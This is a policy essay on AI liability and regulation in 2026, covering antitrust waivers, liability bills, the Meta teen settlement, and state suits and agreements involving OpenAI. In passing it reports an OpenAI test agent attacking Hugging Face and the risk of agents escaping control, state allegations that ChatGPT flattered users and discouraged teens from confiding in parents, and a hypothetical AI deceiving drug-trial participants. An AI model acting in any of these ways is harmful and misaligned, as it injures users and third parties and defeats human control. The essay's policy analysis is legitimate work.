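In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek similar agreement with authoritarian states.

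Agreements between competitors to hold back their products can break antitrust law. Amodei therefore asked the federal government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). Within days of the essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI down. The complaint relied on the companies' public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

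On 15 September Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee that the government should not give AI labs "a liability exemption, which is what they are asking for". He said the best guarantee of safety was for creators to be liable for what they build. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that he repeated the point in a television interview the following week. He said the labs were warning of a 10% chance of extinction while asking the government to relieve them of liability.

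Amodei's essay did not ask for relief from liability. An antitrust waiver would protect companies from the claim that they had conspired to limit competition, but a hospital hacked by an AI agent could still sue the developer for the full damage. Bessent's description fits OpenAI better, since OpenAI had backed Illinois SB 3444 and had asked the White House for liability protection in 2025. Amodei's follow-up essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), lists five principles for legislation, and relief from liability isn't one of them.

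The antitrust request may have become broader as it spread. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an attempt to pass an exemption through Congress. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* described companies seeking a "broad exemption" to coordinate a slowdown. The administration's term "moat-digging" implies that the leading companies wanted to keep out competitors. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson also doubted the sincerity of companies that sought safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. These are reasonable concerns about competition, but they have little to do with whether accident victims can sue.

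Bessent also said that the labs "can slow down any time they want to". A company that slows down alone may lose customers and investors to competitors that don't, which is why Amodei wanted an agreement. Liability could make each company slow down without an agreement, but only if the company expected to pay more in damages than it would profit from staying ahead.

### Proposals to extend liability

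Several proposals from the summer and fall of 2026 would make developers easier to sue. The broadest is a model bill in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable when their models cause catastrophic harm, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The threshold can apply to a single event or to the total over any 12 months, so many smaller harms might also qualify.

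The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and powerful enough to cause such harm. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, a victim could collect full damages from any of them, and the developers would then divide the cost according to their part in the harm. A developer that published a model's weights would remain strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, even if someone else had modified the model. Victims could sue as a class, attorneys general could seek civil penalties, and developers could not force claims into private arbitration.

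The model bill is almost the reverse of Illinois SB 3444. Both apply to disasters of about the same size, but SB 3444 would bar many victims from suing over ordinary carelessness, while the model bill would let them win without proving carelessness. The model bill would also leave negligence and product liability claims in place for smaller harms.

One provision of the bill could weaken deterrence by exempting companies that use or build on a frontier model and voiding contracts that force them to cover the developer's losses. The institute wants to stop developers from pushing liability onto small firms that can't inspect the model. But a power company that connects an agent to its control systems can also prevent accidents by being careful, often more cheaply than the developer can. Only existing law would give it a reason to do so. Rhode Island's bill handles this better, because the developer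 pays only if neither the user nor any intermediary is at fault.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the House draft that would make it easier to sue developers on 7 October as the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to her news release, carried by Targeted News Service. Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft concerns third parties harmed by a developer's agents. Weil considers third parties the least protected group.

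A week earlier, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Hawley's plan would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and would apply criminal penalties for hacking to companies as well as users. Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence. Ball's proposal and SB 3444 both let victims sue reckless developers, so Congress could pass a recklessness standard and still grant developers most of the protection those schemes offer. At Hawley's hearing, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to go further and adopt strict liability. He also warned that prosecutors might struggle to use hacking laws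 that require proof of intent, because legislators wrote them for human offenders.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, focuses on keeping the claims people already have. Its *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that compliance with a federal safety regime "should not itself create immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability". That would rule out even Ball's weakest version. A developer could still show a jury that it had followed federal standards, but the jury could decide that the developer should have done more.

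The rule has a drawback. ARI's earlier *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) acknowledges that immunity can, in principle, encourage companies to be open about their practices. Without immunity as a reward, few companies would volunteer for strict oversight, so ARI would make federal standards mandatory.

### Harms larger than a company can pay for

A company is judgment-proof when it can't pay the damages it owes. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites about $125 billion in damage from Hurricane Katrina and an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. An AI-assisted attack could cause damage on either scale. Victims would not be fully compensated, and the developer would have too little reason to prevent the disaster.

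The earlier formula for when a precaution pays for itself applies only if the developer can pay all the damages, *D*. If its assets and insurance total only *W*, it has reason to spend at most (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × min(*D*, *W*), the drop in the probability of an accident times the smaller of the two sums. Suppose *W* is $500 billion and a disaster would cause $16 trillion in damage. Cutting the probability of the disaster by one percentage point is worth $160 billion to society but only $5 billion to the developer. A precaution that reduced the damage from $16 trillion to $1 trillion would be worth nothing to the developer, since either amount would bankrupt it.

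The problem weakens Bessent's claim that liability is the best guarantee of safety, because he was discussing warnings of human extinction. As Weil points out, nobody could sue after extinction. The problem matters much less for harms of a few billion dollars, which the largest developers could pay for.

#### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's solution is to make developers pay for dangerous incidents that stop short of disaster. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and manipulates people into taking part. Some of them suffer serious side effects, and the developer would have to compensate them. It would also pay punitive damages for the larger catastrophe that a more capable system with the same tendency to deceive might have caused.

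The size of the award depends on how many near misses happen for each catastrophe. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe costing $16 trillion, a developer that pays $16 billion for each near miss bears the full expected cost. If there are only 10, each award would have to be $1.6 trillion, which no insurer would plausibly cover. Weil accepts this limit and says that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may need to approve models before release, as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs.

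OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face shows how hard it would be to calculate damages for near misses. Amodei notes that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If that disaster would cost $300 billion, a jury that thought 1 in 1,000 such incidents would lead to it should award $300 million, while a jury that thought 1 in 100 would lead to it should award $3 billion. Strict liability spares juries from judging how much testing was reasonable, but to set near-miss damages they would have to make a harder judgment about how likely a disaster was when none occurred.

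The Supreme Court has also said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of compensatory damages are constitutional, and near misses often cause little damage to multiply. Large awards would also give developers a strong reason to hide near misses, while the White House is trying to persuade companies to report incidents.

#### Compulsory insurance

A government could require developers to insure against the harm their models might do. Developers would then pay for risk through their premiums before any accident, and insurers would have a reason to check developers' safety practices. Insurance could also correct a developer's overconfidence, because the premium would reflect the insurer's estimate of the danger.

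Insurance works only alongside liability, however. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, call it a complement to clear tort liability, not a replacement. A liability insurer covers what its customer might owe, so if a statute exempts the developer from liability, the insurer has nothing to price or inspect. Weil says insurers would also need much better ways to test models, and regulators would have to estimate the largest harm each system was likely to cause. Victims would still bear any damage beyond the policy limit.

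#### Liability shared among developers

If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and went bankrupt, Friedman would make the other frontier developers pay the damages it couldn't. State insurance guaranty funds work in a similar way when an insurer fails. Each developer would then have a reason to watch its competitors and share safety tools with them. Weil concedes that ordinary liability does little to encourage research on such tools, because the company that pays for it captures only a small part of the benefit.

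Sharing the cost could tempt a developer to take more risks, since others would pay for part of its mistakes. Friedman mainly answers that the others would pay only after the responsible company had run out of money. A government might prefer to step in earlier, for instance to save a company close to a safety breakthrough, and the company could then have to repay the others over time. He also argues that judgment-proof companies, which can't pay for all the harm they might cause, already take risks at other people's expense, and that competitors are better placed than the public to object.

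The formula for dividing the bill is a weaker part of the plan. Friedman suggests basing each developer's share on riskiness, estimated from factors such as computing power, the number of parameters in its models and its revenue from AI. These factors mostly measure size, so a developer that doubled its safety spending without shrinking its models would owe the same share as before. Pooling also can't raise more than the developers are worth. Five developers worth $500 billion each could pay at most $2.5 trillion between them, less than a sixth of the pandemic's estimated cost.

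Developers that monitored each other would need to exchange information and agree on safety practices, which raises the antitrust problem again. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive a legal challenge, but suggests writing an antitrust exemption into the statute to remove any doubt. His plan to make developers pay more might therefore need an antitrust waiver, which Bessent mistook for a release from liability.

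## The case for settling government lawsuits in return for safety terms

A government that settles its lawsuit against a company can obtain safety terms without a new statute and without reducing what the company will owe for future accidents. Meta's August 2026 settlement with the states is the best evidence that this can work, at least for social media. At least eleven states have sued OpenAI, but most of the claims described so far concern children and false advertising, not disasters. The terms that come closest to addressing catastrophic risk are in the agreements OpenAI made with California and Delaware in October 2025, when neither state was suing it for damages.

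### Why attorneys general can act before legislatures

Every state has a law against unfair or deceptive business practices, and attorneys general can use it against products that didn't exist when the legislature passed it. In October 2023, without any new law on social media, a group of states sued Meta under these laws and under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a federal statute that states can also enforce. Meta tried to end the case before trial, but the judge refused in June 2026, according to the California Attorney General's *Ahead of Meta Trial, Attorney General Bonta Secures Critical Win* (2026).

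Lawsuits also produce evidence, which lets a government study a company more closely than most legislators can before they write rules for it. The company has to hand over internal documents, and its executives have to answer questions under oath. Engadget's *Legal experts say Meta's settlement puts YouTube, TikTok and Snap on notice* reports that Meta settled one day after Instagram's top executive faced questions in court about his team's efforts to "limit" his access to data on teen safety. By then the two sides had been negotiating for more than two years with the help of technical experts, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026).

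A company can also agree to terms that a legislature has failed to pass or has no power to impose. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* describes the Meta settlement as a teen-safety framework that lawmakers had long wanted but "could not require". One obstacle is the First Amendment, under which courts have blocked several state laws on minors' use of social media. AI developers could raise similar objections to a statute that dictated what a chatbot may say. A developer that settles gives up most of those objections, though critics see this as a way around the Constitution.

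Finally, a settlement of past claims, unlike a safe harbor, leaves the company fully liable for the next accident.

Speed is a weaker argument for settling. The Meta case took almost three years to reach trial, and the lawsuit was not the only pressure on the company. According to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, credited both the evidence at trial and a bill pending in California.

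### What Meta agreed to

The states alleged that Meta designed Facebook and Instagram to keep young people using them compulsively, misled the public about the dangers and illegally collected data from children under 13. The claims of four states (California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey) went to trial in Oakland on 18 August 2026. Meta settled eight days later without admitting wrongdoing. The judge pressed the lawyers on the agreement's details and approved it the same day for the 29 states in the federal case, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

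Forty-seven states, the District of Columbia and three territories signed. They will receive up to $17.1 billion over ten years, with about $12 billion guaranteed. Texas made its own deal for more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Florida and New Mexico stayed out. States can spend the money on after-school programs, mental health services for young people and similar projects.

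The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main changes for users under 18:

- a limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift;
- a block on use between midnight and 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift;
- a default block on notifications at night and during school hours;
- no counts of likes, and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery;
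- the option of a feed that an algorithm hasn't personalized;
- a response within six hours to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content.

Meta must also estimate the age of every user in the participating states within a year. If it uses a commercially available method, it may misclassify as adults no more than 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds and no more than 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds. For methods Meta develops itself, the limits are 14% and 7% in the first year, and 10% and 5% in the second.

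These error rates are the kind of requirement missing from Illinois SB 3444 and the RISE Act, under which developers would mostly have to publish documents. An outsider can test the age checks and report whether Meta passed. But a low error rate shows only that the checks work, and teenagers may be no better off. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety leader who testified at the trial, told Bansal and Hendrix that Meta should have to reduce the harm young people experience, as measured by someone other than Meta.

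Because the court entered the terms as a judgment, it can penalize Meta for breaking them. A state that believes public health or safety is in immediate danger can go to court without delay. Oversight by the independent auditor is less strict. Meta has a say in choosing the auditor and can reject its recommendations, although it must write a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds. The states apparently have to keep the reports confidential, according to Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit that studies social media. If so, parents and outside researchers will have to rely on the attorneys general to notice a problem and act on it.

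### The clause about YouTube and TikTok

A company that accepts strict safety terms may lose customers to competitors that don't. Meta's settlement addresses this risk by tying about $5.3 billion of the payments, and some of the strictest limits, to what its rivals do.

According to Meta, as reported by the privacy association IAPP, YouTube and TikTok must each adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night-time block and age checks, and pay an amount matching the $5.3 billion. Half of Meta's contingent money depends on YouTube's payment and half on TikTok's. Bansal and Hendrix, working from the settlement itself, report that Snap must also accept equivalent obligations. If the rivals comply, Meta's daily limit falls from two hours to one and its night-time block expands to 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

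Competitors can meet the conduct conditions by settling with the states, becoming subject to a law with equivalent rules, or complying voluntarily with verification. Two further terms protect Meta. If a state gives a competitor a better deal on comparable claims, Meta gets the same treatment. And if a new app gains at least 5 million teenage users who spend at least half an hour a day on it for four months, the condition of industry-wide adoption can lapse.

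A company might sign such a clause because a limit costs it less when its competitors have the same one. Suppose a one-hour limit would cost Meta $3 billion a year if teenagers could move to TikTok, but only $1 billion if TikTok had the same limit. If ending the lawsuit is worth $2 billion a year to Meta, it will refuse to adopt the limit alone but agree to adopt it once TikTok does. The states get a weaker limit now, and the one-hour limit if TikTok adopts it too.

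The clause also gives the states a reason to pursue the rest of the industry. If YouTube and TikTok each paid $5.3 billion and Meta released its own $5.3 billion, the states would collect about $16 billion more, which exceeds the guaranteed payments. A state that fails to meet the condition within ten years loses its share of Meta's contingent money. OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026) quotes California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as saying "We will not be satisfied" until the states had dealt with the whole industry.

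Meta's incentives are mixed. It published an open letter urging YouTube and TikTok to join, but if they refuse, Meta saves $5.3 billion and keeps the looser limits. YouTube and TikTok have little reason to volunteer, because a teenager who reaches Meta's limit can open TikTok instead. The clause will therefore work only if the states can threaten these companies with lawsuits or new laws.

AI developers have the same fear of losing ground. When eight states sued OpenAI in October, the company replied that it wanted policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company" (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). States could offer OpenAI a settlement requiring basic testing immediately, and longer delays before release once Anthropic, Google and other named developers had accepted the same delays. Each company would sign with the states instead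 of with its competitors, which should reduce the antitrust problem with Amodei's proposal for a joint slowdown, though it might not remove it.

The clause would be harder to write for AI. Meta has a few large rivals for teenagers' time, and all of them do business in the United States. The best open-weight AI models come from Chinese companies, and anyone can download and run them without dealing with the developer. If the clause lapsed whenever a strong new competitor appeared, it might not last a year. A clause covering only the leading American developers would last longer, but each of them could still complain about losing customers to the companies it left out.

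### Criticism of the Meta settlement

Some critics think Meta is paying too little. Fortune (2026) called the deal a 1% tax, and the maximum payments of about $1.7 billion a year are a little under 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of about $200 billion. New Mexico, which kept litigating, won a court order in early August requiring Meta to pay for a $567 million fund to repair harm to young people. California has about eighteen times as many people, but its share of the settlement is $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion over ten years. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Fortune (2026) that the national deal was weaker than his own state's.

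The comparison makes New Mexico's result look somewhat better than it is, because Meta can appeal a court order, whereas it has agreed to start paying the other states. Even so, the difference suggests that those states may have given up a lot of money for terms on conduct and a quick end to the trial. Whether they gave up too much depends on how well the design changes work, which nobody will know for a few years.

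Privacy advocates object to the design changes themselves. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that the settlement subjects every adult to age estimation to find the children (EFF 2026). An adult with a new account who declines the check gets a teenager's account after two weeks. The agreement limits how many teenagers Meta may mistake for adults but sets no limit on the opposite error, though misclassified users can appeal. Meta must also watch for adults who behave like teenagers, look for duplicate accounts and examine the friends of children it removes. Nothing in the agreement stops the attorneys general from seeking the resulting data for other investigations.

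EFF also warns that attorneys general could use broad settlement terms to control what people read. Meta has promised to keep teenagers away from content that breaks its rules on "restricted goods". It has used those rules before to remove information about abortion medication. An attorney general who objects to such information could now threaten to sue Meta for not removing enough of it.

AI settlements would face both problems. To stop users from planning an attack, a developer has to examine their conversations, and many people tell chatbots things they would never post on Facebook. A term that banned "harmful" answers would also give each attorney general a say in what counts as harmful. Narrow terms, such as a duty to test whether a model gives usable help with biological weapons, carry much less of this risk.

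Others say the settlement leaves the worst features alone. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, points out that it doesn't address infinite scroll, which lets users scroll without reaching the end of a page. Meetali Jain, whose organization Tech Justice Law also sues OpenAI, thinks it relies too much on parents when Meta should have changed the default algorithm. Clay Calvert, a scholar at the American Enterprise Institute, reports that some critics call the deal "regulatory capture via litigation", which implies that Meta used the lawsuit to shape rules for its competitors. This complaint has some merit, because Meta helped write the standard that YouTube and TikTok are now under pressure to accept. But the states' alternative was a standard that applied to Meta alone, which Meta would have resisted much harder.

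Leah Plunkett, who teaches at Harvard Law School, viewed the settlement more favorably. In the Harvard Gazette's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?* (2026), she called it "paradigm-shifting" for how social media treats young users.

### The state suits against OpenAI

Florida was the first of these states to sue OpenAI, in June 2026. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October, seven weeks after all eight joined the Meta settlement. Texas sued on 23 October and California in November.

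The eight October suits share lawyers and long passages of text, but each state filed in its own courts. The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were not. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states say ChatGPT has encouraged suicide and violence, fed users' delusions and given dangerous medical advice. They also accuse OpenAI of designing models to flatter users and imitate emotion so that people come to depend on them, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Arizona adds that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling parents or friends what they have told the chatbot. Florida raises similar concerns in its suit.

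Several of the allegations concern OpenAI's general approach to safety. The states say the company released one model after another without enough testing and never fulfilled a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. They also warn of "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes, citing what OpenAI has admitted about the attack on Hugging Face. Iowa makes OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents a separate count in its suit.

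OpenAI says ChatGPT already has protections for teenagers, including safeguards against content on self-harm and reminders to take breaks. It also says teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. If that is right, a two-hour limit copied from the Meta settlement would do nothing for the typical teenager, although it might help the few who talk to the chatbot for hours. A time limit also wouldn't change the model's responses to vulnerable people, which are the source of the danger in the worst cases.

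If the October suits move at the pace of the Meta case, they will reach trial around August 2029, and by then OpenAI will probably have replaced its current models several times. Some state courts may move faster, and OpenAI may prefer to settle before its executives have to testify. King told Bansal and Hendrix that AI developers would not have the "5-7 years" that social media companies had to work out how to treat young users.

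### Which claims could reach catastrophic risk

Consumer protection laws usually let a state ask for civil penalties, repayment of customers and an injunction against the illegal conduct. California is also asking for an order to abate what it calls a public nuisance. Penalties might make OpenAI more careful in general, but only an order or agreement about its conduct could require a particular safety measure.

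The safety terms a state can obtain in a settlement depend partly on what it wrote in its complaint. The motion to approve the Meta settlement cites the standard that federal courts in California apply, which is that the agreement must come "within the general scope of the case made by the pleadings". Under that standard, a state that sued only over children's data would have trouble getting a test for biological weapons into a consent decree. The eight states sued OpenAI in state courts, whose rules may differ. A company can also promise more in a separate contract, but a contract is harder to enforce than a court order.

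| What the states allege | A settlement term that would fit | What the term could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT harms teenagers and vulnerable adults | Age checks, parental controls, tests of how models respond to users in crisis | Suicide, violence and other harm to or by individual users |
| OpenAI collects children's data without proper consent | Parental consent and deletion of data | Loss of privacy |
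| OpenAI exaggerates how safe its products are | Evidence for every public claim about safety | Deception; disasters only if the claims concern severe risks |
| OpenAI tests autonomous agents dangerously (Iowa) | Isolated test systems, outside inspection, prompt reports of escapes | Large cyberattacks and loss of control over agents |
| OpenAI is a public nuisance (California) | Removal of the danger that the state proves | Depends on which danger that is |

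The deception claims are the most common, and they are the easiest for a company to satisfy without making anything safer. If a court forbids OpenAI to exaggerate its safety testing, the company can comply by testing more or by claiming less about its tests. To improve safety, a settlement would have to require the tests as well as honest reports of them. The states have some basis for asking for both, because they allege that insufficient testing made OpenAI's assurances false.

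Iowa's count on agents is the most promising for reducing catastrophic risk. A settlement could require OpenAI to test agents on isolated networks and let an outside firm try to break the isolation. Both measures address how the Hugging Face attack began, and would also help contain a more capable agent that tried to spread across the internet. A single state may not have enough leverage to obtain them, but other states could add a similar count to their own complaints.

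As Bernard and Hendrix describe these eight suits, nobody has yet alleged that OpenAI's models help people make biological weapons. Consumer protection law fits that danger poorly, because the victims of an attack would mostly be people OpenAI never misled. States could still argue that the company deceived its customers about its safeguards. A settlement on that basis could cover biological risk, but the legal claim would be much less directly connected to the danger than it is when an unsafe chatbot harms a teenager who used it.

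### OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware

The broadest safety terms that any state has obtained from OpenAI came from charity law. OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. To turn its business into a more conventional for-profit corporation, it had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered. Both supervise charities and could have asked a court to block the change. Investors had made part of their funding conditional on the restructuring, so even a delay would have been expensive.

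In October 2025 both offices agreed not to object. Under California's memorandum, the company's directors must consider only the mission when making safety and security decisions, and a committee of the nonprofit can halt a model's release. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, obtained largely the same terms in a statement of no objection. When the deal closed, the committee's chair was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who sat on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. He had the right to observe the company's board meetings, so he could learn about a planned release before it happened.

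The committee's power covers every kind of danger, including biological weapons and loss of control, which the consumer protection suits address only in part or not at all. Charity law made this possible because it lets an attorney general ask whether the whole business still serves the charity's purpose, and OpenAI's stated purpose covers the safety of all its technology. In a deception suit, an attorney general has to connect each demand to a false statement or a harmed consumer.

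However, the power to halt a release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the agent was still in testing. The power also works only if the committee is willing to use it against a company whose success funds the nonprofit.

OpenAI's promises are harder to enforce than the Meta settlement. No court entered them as an order, so OpenAI would not be in contempt if it broke them. California or Delaware would have to start a new case and prove the breach without an auditor's reports. Users and employees generally can't sue instead of the states, because charity law leaves most enforcement to attorneys general.

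The agreements have not ended the argument over OpenAI's structure. The eight states that sued in October 2026 cite the company's nonprofit status, "largely abandoned" in Bernard and Hendrix's words, as part of a false appearance of safety. California sued a month later, which suggests that it didn't consider its agreement enough to deal with the harms it now alleges.

Other states can't easily copy the approach. No charity controls Google, Meta or SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, so an attorney general has no similar power to approve or block those companies' plans. But OpenAI may need California's and Delaware's cooperation again if it proposes a sale or another change of control. The two states could then ask for an outside monitor and a court order, neither of which they obtained in 2025.

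## The case for setting safety duties by legislation instead of by bargaining

Some critics object to any safety terms in settlements because they think elected legislatures should decide what companies owe the public. A statute binds every company that fits its definitions, and anyone can criticize a bill before it passes. But federal AI bills contain bargains too. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, would impose new duties on large developers and exempt them from state laws on model development for three years. By early December, Congress had passed neither that draft nor any of its rivals.

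### Regulation through litigation

Robert Reich, a former US labor secretary, used the phrase "regulation through litigation" in 1999 to describe government lawsuits against tobacco and gun companies. He soon dismissed the practice as "faux legislation". The economist W. Kip Viscusi set out the criticism at length in a book he edited, *Regulation through Litigation* (2002).

One complaint about bargaining is that the parties negotiate in private. Privacy groups, for instance, could object to the age checks in Meta's settlement only after the judge had approved it. By contrast, the sponsors of the June draft bill collected comments for seven weeks and then rewrote it. Public Knowledge, a technology policy group, had opposed the draft because it would have stopped states from passing even mild transparency rules. The group endorsed the bill after the sponsors narrowed that provision, according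 to Capitol Releases.

A settlement also binds only the companies that sign it. If OpenAI agreed to isolate its test systems, Google could go on testing as before. Meta's deal tries to address this with payments that depend on its rivals, but the states still have to persuade those rivals or defeat them. The June draft would apply its strictest duties to any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with its affiliates, took in over $500 million the year before. A new competitor would be covered once it met both criteria, without anyone having to sue it first.

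Money can also distort what officials ask for. An attorney general choosing between another $500 million and outside inspection of a developer's test systems has a political reason to take the money, because voters will notice it sooner. States sometimes hire private law firms for a share of the award, and a firm paid this way earns nothing from a safety requirement. Viscusi adds that a large settlement can work like a tax that no legislature voted for, since the company passes the cost on to its customers.

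The charge that settlements bypass elected government is only partly fair, because voters elect the attorney general in 43 states. But those voters elect only their own state's attorney general, and a change that Iowa forced on ChatGPT would probably also affect users in the other 49 states.

Defenders of settlements reply that legislatures often act late or not at all. Congress did not let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco until 2009, eleven years after the states' settlement. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the Senate's AI safety talks had stalled by late September 2026 and that the negotiators expected no committee action before the November election. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that President Trump's opposition to regulation was another obstacle. Florida's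 lawsuit against OpenAI had by then been under way since June.

This reply works less well for state legislatures. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI safety without being prompted by a settlement. Bullock (2026) notes in *Congress Should Do Something* that state AI laws have been much easier to pass than federal ones. An attorney general who wants safety tests could therefore ask the state's own legislature to require them. A state would struggle to check the results, though, because it has far fewer technical staff and far less regulatory experience than the federal government.

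### What officials may threaten

An official who offers to drop a claim is also threatening to pursue it. Such threats are normally lawful, but the First Amendment forbids officials from using them to punish or suppress speech.

The Supreme Court applied this rule unanimously in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo headed the New York agency that regulates insurers, which was investigating insurance that the NRA, a gun rights group, promoted to its members. Some of the policies broke state law. The NRA alleged that Vullo privately told Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that she would be less interested in its other violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's and two other companies later signed consent orders, paid fines and agreed to stop providing NRA-endorsed insurance, even where it was lawful.

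The Court held that, if the NRA's account was true, Vullo had used her power over insurers to punish the NRA for its views. She could still criticize the group and penalize insurers for real violations. In 2025 an appeals court ruled that she didn't have to pay damages, because the law hadn't been clear enough in 2018. Officials who make a similar threat today will find that defense harder to use.

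Vullo's alleged offer was a kind of forbearance, and it was unlawful because of what she wanted in return. A state can offer to drop a consumer protection suit if OpenAI isolates its test systems. But it can't offer this in exchange for OpenAI ending its campaign against a bill, or press a cloud provider to stop serving a developer because of the developer's politics.

A ban on certain chatbot answers is harder to classify. If courts treat those answers as protected speech, the ban might be open to challenge even after the developer has agreed to it. The NRA could sue over the pressure behind the insurers' consent orders although it never signed them, and a chatbot's users might try to sue over similar pressure on the developer.

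In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the government pressured the company to drop safety conditions. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, which can shut a supplier out of defense work.

In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anthropic has asked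 the full court to rehear the case.

The California ruling shows the risk of mixing legal threats with complaints about a company's opinions. If an attorney general attacked a developer for opposing a bill and sued it a week later, the developer could argue that the suit was retaliation, even if the underlying claim was sound. The appeals ruling suggests that the federal government has more freedom to act when it can give a security reason. It could use that freedom to demand safety commitments or, as it did here, to punish a company for insisting on them. A developer can't be sure that the commitments one administration wants will be acceptable to the next.

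Bullock uses another clash between the administration and Anthropic to argue for legislation. On 12 June the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from the company's Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing it from everyone. Bullock objects that officials improvised the order from powers meant for other purposes and gave the company no due process. He doesn't say whether the danger justified the order.

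The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the June draft, would replace such improvisation with a procedure. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders against a frontier model, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. This would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. The Pentagon could still reject a supplier on other grounds, so the procedure would have done little for Anthropic in the supply-chain dispute.

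### Duties and preemption in the June draft

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wrote the June draft with Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who later proposed the CLAIM Act. Much of it comes from the state laws it would displace. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the two and sets out the main duties. A large developer would have to:

- publish its methods for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and review them at least once a year;
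- publish a report on each new frontier model by the time of its release;
- report critical safety incidents to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
- hire a licensed auditor within a year of enactment and every six months after that.

Under the draft, loss of control over a model would count as a critical incident even if it caused no harm. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack, which California officials considered too minor to fall under their own law.

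Auditors would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Bullock points out that the draft might not require a developer to fix what the auditor found inadequate, though it clearly penalizes a company that refuses to hire an auditor or withholds records. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million for a violation that lasted a year.

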